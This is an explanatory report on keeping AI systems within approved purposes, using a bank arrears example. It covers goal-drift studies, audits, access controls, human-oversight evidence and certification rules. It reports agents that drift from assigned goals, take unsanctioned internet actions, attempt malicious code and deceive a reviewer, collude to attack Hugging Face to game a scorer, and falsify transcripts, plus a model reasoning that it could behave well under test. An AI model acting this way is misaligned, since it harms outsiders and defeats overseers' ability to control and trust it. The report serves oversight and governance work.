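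A second experiment tested whether a temporary subgoal could become permanent. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini, a small model, drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few it should have sold.

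Failing to sell was generally the more common fault. The equivalent at the bank would be an agent that stops recommending loans when told to but leaves customers on the marketing list. An assessor who looked only at the agent's new actions would miss this failure.

The agents' distance from the original instruction in a long text doesn't seem to have caused the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, the agents increasingly failed to act on their goal. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

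*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with models from 2025. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the temporary goal had lasted 32 steps. Many of the others identified the right goal and bought the right shares with new money, but kept the wrong shares already in the portfolio.

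A bank could easily recreate this problem by replacing its supplier's agent halfway through a set of cases and giving the new agent the old one's notes. A test that started the new agent on fresh cases would be falsely reassuring.

Changing an agent's instructions halfway through didn't always work either. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the standing instructions with the emissions goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually did. If the bank narrowed its approved purpose in March, it would need to check that cases already open followed the new wording.

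These experiments use stark choices and constant pressure that would be rare in an arrears department. Menon and colleagues ran only ten simulations per condition, and their tests in a simulated emergency room suggest that inherited drift varies a lot with the setting. Both studies examine only goals given to the agent as instructions, so they don't show how stable a goal is when a model has learned it in training.

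### Tests against published principles

Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against three such documents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test required only the documents and the models' answers, so an outsider could repeat it without access to training data or model internals.

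They split the documents into 118 statements and had a language model write prompts to test each one. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. Another model then judged whether each answer complied with the statement.

The main measure tests a deliberately minimal expectation, that a developer's model complies with the developer's own principles when a model from the same developer is the judge. Anthropic's models complied in about 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. Google's score may be lower partly because its document was a set of rules from 2022 for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow.

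These percentages don't show how often the models break their principles in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores changed little when judges from three companies assessed every model, so judges favouring their own developer's models doesn't seem to have been a large problem, though all three could still make the same mistakes.

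One such mistake came from the wording of an OpenAI principle, under which models should help prevent imminent harm but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When users described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, which is what almost anyone would want. The judges marked this as a violation because they applied the text literally.

A test of the bank's system against its purpose statement could go wrong in the same way. If the statement mentions only "repayment plans", a judge might fail the system for telling a customer about a charity that could clear the debt. It might also pass a plan that is affordable on paper but leaves the customer nothing for heating. So someone has to read a sample of the judgments, including the passes.

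A company can also make testing somewhat more independent by having a competitor do it. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as flattery, self-preservation and helping users do harm. Anthropic ran its tests in simulations with some of OpenAI's external safeguards switched off, so its findings describe how the models behave in unusual conditions.

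### Agents on real systems in 2026

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes a test of hacking skill. AISI ran a security challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using agents built on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing the code. The reviewer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

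AISI concluded that the agents did these things to complete their assigned task. Their objective hadn't changed, but they had adopted subgoals that nobody had approved. This is a far more serious version of writing to the customer's employer in the bank example.

The rate of about 8 per cent (10 of 122 runs) is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. Still, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

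The average also combines models with very different results. Of the 10 runs with such actions, nine were from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was from the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs of other models had none. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so a repeat of the test could easily give a much higher or lower number.

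METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger incident at OpenAI in the same month. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, where they were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

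The agents seem to have aimed mainly to satisfy the benchmark's automated scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unnoticed faults in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, so a clearer statement of scope might not have stopped them.

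The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example here of agents exploiting a scoring rule, and it suggests a test the bank could run. Every arrears department has customers for whom no affordable plan exists, and an agent under pressure to close such a case has an incentive to record income the customer doesn't have. The assessor should include such cases and check that the agent reports that no affordable plan exists.

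METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Few outside assessors get nearly this much access, but it still left gaps.

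The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. This weakens any audit that relies on logs. The audit method of Tschantz and colleagues, for example, depends on the log being a true record of what the system did. If an agent can alter the log, even a perfect match between the log and the approved purpose doesn't show that the system kept to that purpose.

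It is also impossible to calculate from these numbers how many of OpenAI's agents would have joined an attack if they could, because many never found the others and many had tasks they could solve properly. Investigators also can't determine from the transcripts alone where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which might take weeks or months to establish. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether the agents learned in training to pursue high scores or cheated because their tasks were impossible.

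### When a system recognises a test

A system that can tell tests from ordinary work may behave well only in tests, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. If training mostly rewards good behaviour in situations that look artificial, a model can learn to behave well only in those situations. Test cases often look artificial because they have tidy records, invented names and easy opportunities to misbehave.

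A model can also reason explicitly about whether it is being tested. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' conversations, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the claimed authorisation, found that it didn't exist, and refused, so its behaviour would have looked exemplary to anyone who saw only the answer.

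The written reasoning exposed that model, but one that wrote less would have passed. Treutlein and colleagues say that saboteurs that recognise an audit might evade it by behaving well until deployment, but they didn't test any that had learned to do this.

Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. In March 2026 Anthropic published work on a "realism win rate", which measures how easy it is to tell its test conversations from real use. It also tried giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments. The bank could similarly build test cases from past arrears files, but it would have to protect the privacy of the customers in them.

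Agents may also behave worse when they mistake a real situation for a fictional one, for example by treating a real person carelessly. AISI can't say with certainty when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. A test can therefore overstate as well as understate how badly a system would behave in actual use.

### How much a clean result is worth

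The table uses the published detection rates to roughly estimate the chance that the bank's system has a hidden objective even though an audit found nothing. It assumes that the assessor put that chance at 20 per cent before the audit, and that the audit never flags a system without one.

| Chance that the audit finds a hidden objective if there is one | Remaining chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
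|---|---|
| 22.2% (AuditBench's hardest models, average) | 16% |
| 58.0% (AuditBench's best tool, all models) | 10% |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 1% |

The assessor has learned very little from the first audit. Experienced people with more time would probably do better than AuditBench's agent, which used a fairly small model. But the assessor would need evidence of that, ideally from a trial in which the same people looked for an objective that someone had planted in a copy of the bank's system.

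Tests can also miss rare faults. If a system completes 300 independent test cases without departing from its purpose, the true rate of departures could still be as high as 1 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). At that rate, a bank that handles 50,000 cases a year would have about 500 departures. The 1 per cent limit holds only if the system treats test cases like real ones. If it recognises test cases and behaves differently in them, the rate in ordinary use could be almost anything.

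A departure in a test is much more informative than a clean result, because it proves that the system can act that way under at least one set of conditions. The bank can then investigate whether those conditions occur in its own work. After a clean result, the bank has no specific conditions to investigate, and it still has to decide how much to let the system do.

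## How can limits on purpose be enforced while a system runs?

Even if a bank can't tell from tests whether its system has an unapproved objective, it can limit what the system sees and does. It can check each request for data against approved purposes, restrict the system's permissions, and ask a person to approve anything new. These controls work fairly well when a system openly departs from its purpose, but much less well when it states an approved purpose and serves another. People are also poor at catching bad requests.

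### Checking each request against a label

Purpose-based access control labels data with permitted purposes and compares every request with the label. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic" databases, which tagged data with allowed purposes when it was collected. In 2008, Byun and Li defined a precise rule for it in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*.

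The rule arranges purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Suppose the bank's tree starts from "general" and has three branches:

- Account services, which covers statements and fraud checks.
- Arrears support, which covers repayment plans and early warnings.
- Marketing, which covers loan offers and savings offers.

Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it, and a prohibition overrides a permission. So

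permitted purposes = (allowed purposes and their descendants) − (prohibited purposes, their descendants and their ancestors).

The database releases the data only if the purpose stated in the request belongs to this set. For the bank, the rule gives these results:

| Data | Allowed | Prohibited | Request "for repayment plans" | Request "for loan offers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary payments | Account services, arrears support | Marketing | Released | Refused |
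| Pharmacy payments | Account services | Arrears support, marketing | Refused | Refused |
| Email address of a customer who accepts marketing | General | None | Released | Released |

A prohibition on one purpose also covers any broader purpose that includes it, so that nobody can avoid the prohibition by stating a vaguer purpose. If early warnings were the only use of salary payments that the bank prohibited, a request to use them "for arrears support" would fail because arrears support might include early warnings, but a request "for repayment plans" would still succeed.

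The check also has to cover the conditions in a query. An agent could ask for the names of customers who spend more than £50 a month at pharmacies. The answer would contain only names, but it would reveal that each customer listed spends that much. Byun and Li therefore check the data that a query uses to select records as well as the data it returns.

In tests on 100,000 synthetic records, queries slowed most when every value had its own label, but suitable indexes removed most of the delay. The labels doubled the size of a table with very small records.

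A more serious difficulty is that Byun and Li assumed organisations would rarely change the tree of purposes. A system that proposes new purposes would change it often, and each change can have effects that nobody notices. If an administrator adds a purpose under "arrears support", salary data immediately becomes available for that purpose, although nobody has reconsidered the data's label.

### Permissions for one task

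A purpose label doesn't limit how much data an agent requests. An agent preparing one repayment plan could request every customer's salary records "for repayment plans", and the database would release them. To prevent this, the bank can limit the agent's permissions to what the task requires.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a gateway between the agent and its tools. When an employee asks for a repayment plan for one customer, the gateway turns the request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate might allow the agent to read that customer's salary payments and create one draft plan. It can only narrow the agent's standing permissions. The gateway then hides tools the task doesn't need, such as bulk export, and rejects any call that names a different customer. It derives the certificate only from the employee's message, so an instruction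 hidden in a customer's email can't add permissions.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials, using 34 synthetic tasks with three repeats per model, and no unsafe action was completed. The gateway still accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates between 9 and 27 per cent, and relied on a reviewer to catch them. A stricter version accepted no unsafe drafts but also blocked a lot of useful work. These results come from the system's own designers.

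*AC4A* (2026) grants agents permissions for particular resources and also covers agents that work through a web browser. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for organisations to write rules that software enforces while an agent runs.

An agent with only the permissions its plan needs may still have too much access, because the plan itself may be needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field. The bank's agent could estimate income from six months of salary payments on the bank's own computers, or it could send all card payments to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs access to the card payments, but the agent can do the task without that plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and request more only if it finds none.

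A restriction in the policy can also be left out of the credential that a tool checks. If the bank approves "send the plan to the customer" but issues a credential that simply permits sending email, the mail service will accept a message to the sales team, because the credential is valid and the service can't detect the missing restriction.

### Memory, tools and steps

An agent limited to one customer at a time can still compile a marketing list if it remembers each customer's income. The AEPD advises organisations to consider dividing an agent's memory by processing operation, by case and by user. The division can be physical, or software can enforce it within shared storage. Users may also need a way to switch off stored memory. The AEPD distinguishes this from telling the agent to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the information in memory.

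The same principle applies to steps within a task. In the AEPD's example, an agent that answers emails doesn't need the recipient's name to check grammar, and doesn't need to analyse the message to send it. The bank could similarly let one component estimate income and pass only an affordable instalment to the component that writes the letter.

The AEPD recommends listing the services an agent is permitted to use for each processing operation, and checking what the agent sends to a tool and what comes back. It also suggests that people fix the main stages of a task and leave only the details to the agent. The bank could fix four stages: estimate income, calculate an instalment, draft an offer and wait for confirmation. If ordinary software controls the sequence, the agent couldn't add a stage that ranks customers for loans.

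"Circuit breakers" stop an agent automatically when it gets stuck in a loop, departs from its goal or starts reading records in bulk. Hard limits on the number of steps are a crude backstop, since an agent might compile a marketing list in two or three steps, but they limit how far an unnoticed error can spread.

Such limits have to apply to what all the agents do together. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. If the bank allowed each agent to open 50 customer records, 20 agents could open 1,000.

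Limits on running totals can work well. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the agreed total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all violations and blocked none of the harmless control runs. An agent built on a different model never exceeded the agreed total even without a guard, so the benefit depends on the model.

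### Logs and triggers for a new review

The AEPD wants organisations to be able to trace where data came from, who transformed or used them and when, and for what purpose. For an income estimate, the log should therefore identify the records, the component that read them and the stated purpose. It should also record where the estimate went, because the destination is evidence of whether the estimate was used for that purpose.

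The agent must not be able to edit this log, because METR found falsified passages in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. The log is also a new collection of personal data. The AEPD's remedies include replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates, but a bank that deletes its logs early may not be able to investigate a complaint.

Some events should prompt the bank to review the system again:

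- The agent opens a database outside its normal work, or reads health data it doesn't need.
- The supplier updates the model or changes the contract.
- A tool starts to behave differently, for example by forwarding data to another company, even though its name and inputs remain the same.
- Someone adds a purpose or withdraws one.

The AEPD recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases after a technical change and comparing the results with reference answers. Withdrawing a purpose requires more than cancelling the agent's credentials. Zhou and Zhang explain that cancelling them can block future look-ups, but it doesn't stop a request that another service has already received or recall information that someone has already read. If the bank withdrew the early-warning purpose in May, it would also have to find any warnings still waiting to go out.

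### When the declared purpose is not the real one

All these controls depend to some extent on the stated purpose being true. Byun and Li acknowledge that asking users to state their purpose "requires complete trust on the users". They add a second check that lets only people in certain roles state certain purposes, and can also restrict this to office hours.

Checking the purpose label on each request would stop the bank's arrears agent from requesting records of salary payments "for loan offers". The agent could still request them "for repayment plans" and then use them to rank customers for loans. The label records only the purpose the agent declared, so the database receives the same request whichever way the agent uses the records.

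The bank can enforce purpose limits better by having its case-management software, rather than the agent, set the purpose. It can also use information-flow control, which applies restrictions on data to anything computed from them. A loan ranking based on salary payments would then inherit the ban on marketing, and the marketing database could reject it. Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems, including CaMeL and Fides. These systems depend on accurate labels and on the software tracking every route the data can take.

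A forbidden fact can also influence an agent's actions without the influence being visible in any single run, as in the earlier example of payment dates that depend on pharmacy payments. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags an acceptable run can't detect any violation of this kind. This follows almost directly from the definition, because each run is acceptable on its own.

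They also tested nine language models as monitors. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the violation in 30 attempts each, and the ninth blocked it three times. When the models saw two runs together, eight of the nine flagged it every time.

The bank could run some cases twice, once with the pharmacy payments and once without, and compare the results. Withholding the pharmacy payments altogether is simpler and more reliable, since the agent can't act on data it never receives. But the agent needs salary payments for repayment plans, so the bank would have to rely on controlling where the results from that data can go.

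### What the person approving a purpose needs

When a system proposes a new purpose, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Dubai's rule for high-risk processing permits a purpose that a person has approved, but doesn't say what approval involves. For approval to be a real check, a manager considering the early-warning scheme should at least see:

- the purpose, in words specific enough to exclude other uses;
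- which records the system would read, about whom, and for how long;
- what would happen to customers, including those the system wrongly identifies;
- why the new purpose is compatible with the reason the bank collected the data; and
- what additional access the system would gain, and whether a less intrusive method would do.

The manager must be able to refuse, narrow or postpone the proposal, and to withdraw approval later. If the manager doesn't answer, the system must not start. The AEPD adds that supervisors need relevant training, enough time, freedom from pressure and the authority to change the outcome. A manager whose bonus depends on loan sales would be a bad choice to decide on a marketing purpose.

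Sometimes nobody can judge a proposal without first looking at some data. Zhou and Zhang suggest approving a limited exploration before deciding on the full request. The bank might let the system use aggregate records to test whether stopped wages are linked to arrears, then decide whether to let it search individual accounts.

### How well people catch bad requests

Research on human oversight is discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, and that agencies should have to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Lazcoz and de Hert are less pessimistic in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (2022).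 They think human intervention can be meaningful, but only if the organisation plans and evaluates it through impact assessments.

In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of human oversight, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. The professionals were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it.

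The problem seems to be that these professionals' willingness to follow a recommendation didn't depend on whether it was fair. They didn't simply obey the computer; according to an earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024), they largely ignored the advice. The experiment concerned decisions about individuals, so it is only indirect evidence about managers who approve purposes.

Evidence about agents' requests comes mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement from August 2026, states that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had reported an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's data, gives more telling figures from a test with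 dangerous commands:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that human testers caught | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Dangerous commands that an automated classifier caught | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Human catch rate early in a session | about 17% |
| Human catch rate after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |

The decline within a session suggests fatigue, but even fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands in six. The AEPD suggests that two people might check decisions with a serious impact. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and erred independently, together they would catch about 25 per cent. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

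Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The figures also don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. More importantly for purpose limitation, a classifier that looks for dangerous commands might allow a query that ranks customers for loans, because the query deletes nothing and could stay entirely within the bank's own systems.

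Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they want to revise it, and the figure doesn't show whether they reject the right plans. Still, people evidently do refuse when asked about a whole plan.

### Approving actions, purposes or principles

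The bank can ask a person to approve each action, each new purpose, or a set of principles under which the system chooses its own purposes. The table compares these options using invented figures of 50,000 cases a year, 12 actions per case, and one new proposal a month.

| What a person approves | Decisions a year | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 600,000 | Purposes that emerge only from many harmless-looking actions |
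| Each new purpose | 12 | Intrusive means to an approved purpose, and agents that declare one purpose and serve another |
| A set of principles | 1 | The same faults, and also harmful purposes that fit the wording |

Having people approve each action is probably the worst use of their time, even though it looks like the strictest control. At 20 seconds a decision, the reviews would take more than 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time employees. Each employee would reach 50 prompts within 17 minutes, and after that many, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer might never learn that the agent was compiling a list, because each income check would look reasonable on its own.

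Approving a set of principles takes the least work, but nobody then considers the early-warning scheme or the marketing list before it starts.

Approving each purpose seems the best compromise. The manager can spend half a day on a proposal, ask questions and consult the people affected. Automated limits can handle routine actions, and the bank can require individual approval only for actions that are unusual or hard to undo. The AEPD gives permanent deletion, payments and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, to reduce repeated prompts.

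The bank would still need evidence that its managers notice bad proposals. The AEPD recommends regular audits of whether human supervision is effective. For example, the bank could mix a few deliberately flawed proposals, such as a loan-marketing scheme described as financial support, with the real ones and count how many of the flawed ones the managers refuse.

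## What must be shown before a system is certified?

A bank that has approved its purposes carefully may want an independent body to confirm this, and for high-risk processing in Dubai's financial centre it must get that confirmation. To meet certifiers' requirements on purpose limitation, applicants mostly have to provide documents that list their purposes, give the reasons for them, and set out a procedure for handling changes. Few schemes require anyone to test what the trained system does with the data. A certificate is therefore better evidence that an organisation has procedures than that its system serves the approved purpose.

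### Certification under Regulation 10

Dubai's Commissioner of Data Protection published an accreditation and certification framework in September 2024, a year after Regulation 10 took effect. According to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024), Part 1 covers how organisations apply to the Commissioner to become accredited certification bodies, and Part 2 governs how those bodies certify a system for high-risk processing. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, a machine-generated summary, adds that certifiers must be independent, know the subject and have procedures for complaints and disputes.

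A certificate covers one system, not the company that uses it, according to Malik (2026) in *DIFC Regulation 10*, a guide from the compliance-software company Vanta. After having its arrears system certified, the bank would need a second certificate for a high-risk recruitment tool. Malik expects certifiers to ask for the bank's register of AI systems and its plain-language explanations of the processing. Regulation 10, as reproduced in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), requires the register to cover use cases, the necessity and proportionality of the processing, and the outside parties with whom the organisation regularly shares data. A certifier could use the register to check purpose by comparing it with the system's actual permissions.

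Neither Malik's guide nor GCC LexAI's summary names an audit criterion for human-defined or human-approved purposes. Regulation 10 lists the restriction on purposes and compliance with the certification requirements as separate conditions for high-risk processing. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that the bank complies with the restriction on purposes.

To check that restriction for the bank's early-warning scheme, a certifier would need documents showing what wording the manager approved and when. The certifier would also need to confirm that the system waits for an answer, which requires running it. The certifier could let the system make a proposal, leave it unanswered for a week, and check that the system has opened no accounts for the new purpose.

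The DIFC tests systems through a programme called the Regulation 10 Accelerator. GCC LexAI reports that applicants must supply a design document and demonstration materials, such as a demo on a testing platform. An applicant's demonstration will probably show the system doing what it should, and is less likely to show what an agent does with a case that has no good solution.

Regulation 10 also lets any affected party, including a customer, request proof that a system meets the applicable audit and certification requirements. The bank may redact this proof, just as it may redact the evidence about its algorithm, so a customer might learn that the system is certified without learning which purposes the certifier looked at.

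### Approved certifiers and the proposed Regulation 11

The Commissioner has accredited at least two certifiers, if their business partners' descriptions are correct. In November 2025 Pinsent Masons called White Label Consultancy the only external body with DIFC approval. By September 2026 Malik was describing another firm, Middle East Privacy, as an accredited certification body. The DIFC keeps a list of approved bodies, according to The Executive Brief's *DIFC starts 30-day AI data rules consultation, with new Regulation 11 underway*.

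No one seems to have publicly named a certified system. This is a little surprising, since Noqta gives January 2026 as the compliance deadline and many financial firms in the district presumably use software to assess people. Some firms may hold certificates without advertising them. Others may have classed their processing as not high-risk, which they have an incentive to do. In the version of its commentary on Mondaq, Mayer Brown expected further guidance on certification during 2026.

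The proposed Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise other accreditation and certification schemes. Hadef & Partners think this could spare a firm with a robust outside certificate a completely separate DIFC process. That would help companies that operate in several countries, and there is little reason to repeat a good security audit.

But the effect on purpose limitation would depend on which schemes the Commissioner recognised. Some international certificates cover a company's management procedures rather than a particular system. If the Commissioner accepted one of those as equivalent, the bank would still have to limit its arrears system to purposes defined or approved by humans, but possibly no certifier would have examined that system. The Commissioner could avoid this by recognising an outside certificate only for the requirements its certifier had checked.

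### What a GDPR certificate covers

Certification under Article 42 of the GDPR is voluntary and applies to processing operations, so the bank could seek a certificate for the way it handles data when it offers repayment plans. It couldn't get one for itself as a whole, or for a software product that nobody is using to process data. The British ICO's accreditation requirements define certification as an "impartial, third-party attestation" that the applicant has fulfilled the criteria.

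Article 43 lets each EU country decide whether its data-protection authority, its national accreditation body or both will accredit certifiers. In the United Kingdom, the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredits them under an agreement with the ICO (2022). A certificate lasts up to three years. The certifier can renew it, or withdraw it if the organisation stops meeting the criteria.

Under Article 42(4), a certificate does not reduce the controller's responsibility. The bank can use it as part of its evidence of compliance, and a regulator must consider it when deciding on a fine. But if the bank's certified arrears system began ranking customers for loan marketing, the bank would be as liable as if it had no certificate. The ranking would also fall outside the certified operation, so the certificate would be weak evidence in the bank's defence.

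The European Data Protection Board has approved some certification criteria for use throughout the EU as European Data Protection Seals. Europrivacy was the first, in 2022. BC 5701, written by the Dutch company Brand Compliance, began as a national scheme and became a European seal in 2024. Both schemes cover many kinds of processing. Because GDPR criteria have to reflect the regulation's principles, including purpose limitation, applicants under either seal have to specify their purposes and avoid incompatible uses. A scheme written for prediction systems can include more precise questions.

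### A programme for prediction systems in hospitals

*Certification program for processing personal data in the context of prediction systems* (Pohle, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) sets out 14 criteria for what an applicant would have to show. Researchers at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin and a Berlin consultancy developed the program within a German research project that uses routine patient data to predict falls in hospital. They describe it as a preliminary stage for a GDPR certificate, and it is not an approved seal.

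The programme allows two purposes, training and usage. Training uses a hospital's historical treatment records to develop a prediction model. The applicant must first anonymise the records and, if necessary, convert them into synthetic ones (artificial records that imitate real ones). In usage, one project partner applies the trained model to its patients and sends the results to specially trained professionals. Applicants must meet the data-protection requirements separately for each purpose.

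This separation helps because the two purposes affect different people. Training uses past patients' records. Usage involves current patients and nurses, whose data the system processes to document care and to show that they use the system safely. If a hospital also used the nurses' data to rate their performance, an assessor could see at once that neither purpose covers that use. A bank under a similar scheme would have to list training on old arrears cases separately from offering repayment plans.

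However, anonymisation limits what the purpose criteria can achieve. The partners must agree not to use personal data for anything outside the programme, but that agreement may not cover a model trained on anonymised records, so the hospital could still sell the model to an insurer, as in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example.

#### Specifying a purpose

Criterion 4 requires a description of purpose detailed enough to determine "what kind of processing is and is not included". Applicants must make their purposes "as narrow as possible" and add more detailed sub-purposes, such as checking data quality, comparing the precision of predictions or making backups. They must also record why they chose each purpose and explain the purposes to patients in language they can understand. Assessors check how readable the explanation is.

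The sub-purposes are probably the best idea in this criterion. An organisation can hide a new activity more easily under one broad purpose than in a list of specific tasks. The bank might list "estimate income" and "calculate an affordable instalment" under its repayment plans. A query that ranked customers for loans would match neither, and software could flag the mismatch before anyone had to argue about what "affordable repayment plans" means.

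#### Limiting changes

The programme also requires applicants to monitor every change to the technical and organisational system behind a purpose. They have to look for changes in the wording of the purpose, the recipients, the categories of data and other parts of the technical process. Then they compare the risk with their original assessment. The table applies the programme's method to the bank:

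| Effect of the change | What the applicant must do | A possible case at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No higher or different risk | May continue on the original legal basis | Replacing the program that formats letters |
| Higher or different risk, which safeguards can reduce to the original level | May continue, but informs the people concerned if possible | Reading one more type of account record, with strict limits on access |
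| Higher risk that safeguards can't reduce to the original level | Must show a new legal basis, for example fresh consent | Ranking customers in arrears for loan marketing |

This method has an advantage over the law, which applies a compatibility test when an organisation has a new purpose. An organisation may drift into a new purpose without ever realising it. Under the programme, an applicant must carry out a review when a recipient or data category changes, even if everyone believes the purpose is the same.

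Pohle and colleagues' method relies too heavily on risk. They tell applicants to consider all five factors in the GDPR's compatibility test, but the classification depends only on whether the risk has risen and whether safeguards can lower it. A use with no connection to the original purpose could pass if it seemed harmless. The method's duty to inform people is also looser than the GDPR's general duty to give notice of a new purpose, which applies whatever the risk.

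Applicants would also do this assessment themselves. The bank would decide whether its early-warning scheme creates a different kind of risk, and it would have a commercial reason to find that it doesn't. An assessor could ask to see the changes the bank had put in the last category. If there were none after several years, the bank might have been very careful, but more likely it had judged its own changes too leniently.

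#### Excluding automated decisions

Pohle and colleagues exclude systems that make decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, writing that such processing "cannot and must not fall under the scope of this scheme". The model may predict that a patient is likely to fall, but the nurse has to decide what to do. A system that refused repayment plans by itself could not get a certificate under rules like these.

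The programme limits its scope partly to make assessments cheaper. That is reasonable for a first scheme, but it leaves out the systems where an outside check would be most valuable.

Applicants must also show that, in practice, staff don't simply follow the model. The programme is too optimistic in treating uncritical reliance as "largely excluded through staff training and internal guidelines", because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased system as readily as a fair one. An assessor would learn more from records of how often nurses reject predictions, and whether they reject wrong ones more often than right ones.

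#### The evidence on purpose

For criterion 4, applicants submit a record of their processing, a list of purposes and sub-purposes, and documents on access rights, data minimisation or anonymisation. They also submit their reasons for the wording and a record of what they have done to comply. Assessors check these documents, carry out a legal review of unclear terms and interview the data protection officer. After a year, they look at a random sample.

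The programme requires the officer to be independent and the applicant to document its reasons whenever it ignores the officer's advice. An assessor could therefore learn from the interview that the officer objected to a new use of the data and that management went ahead anyway.

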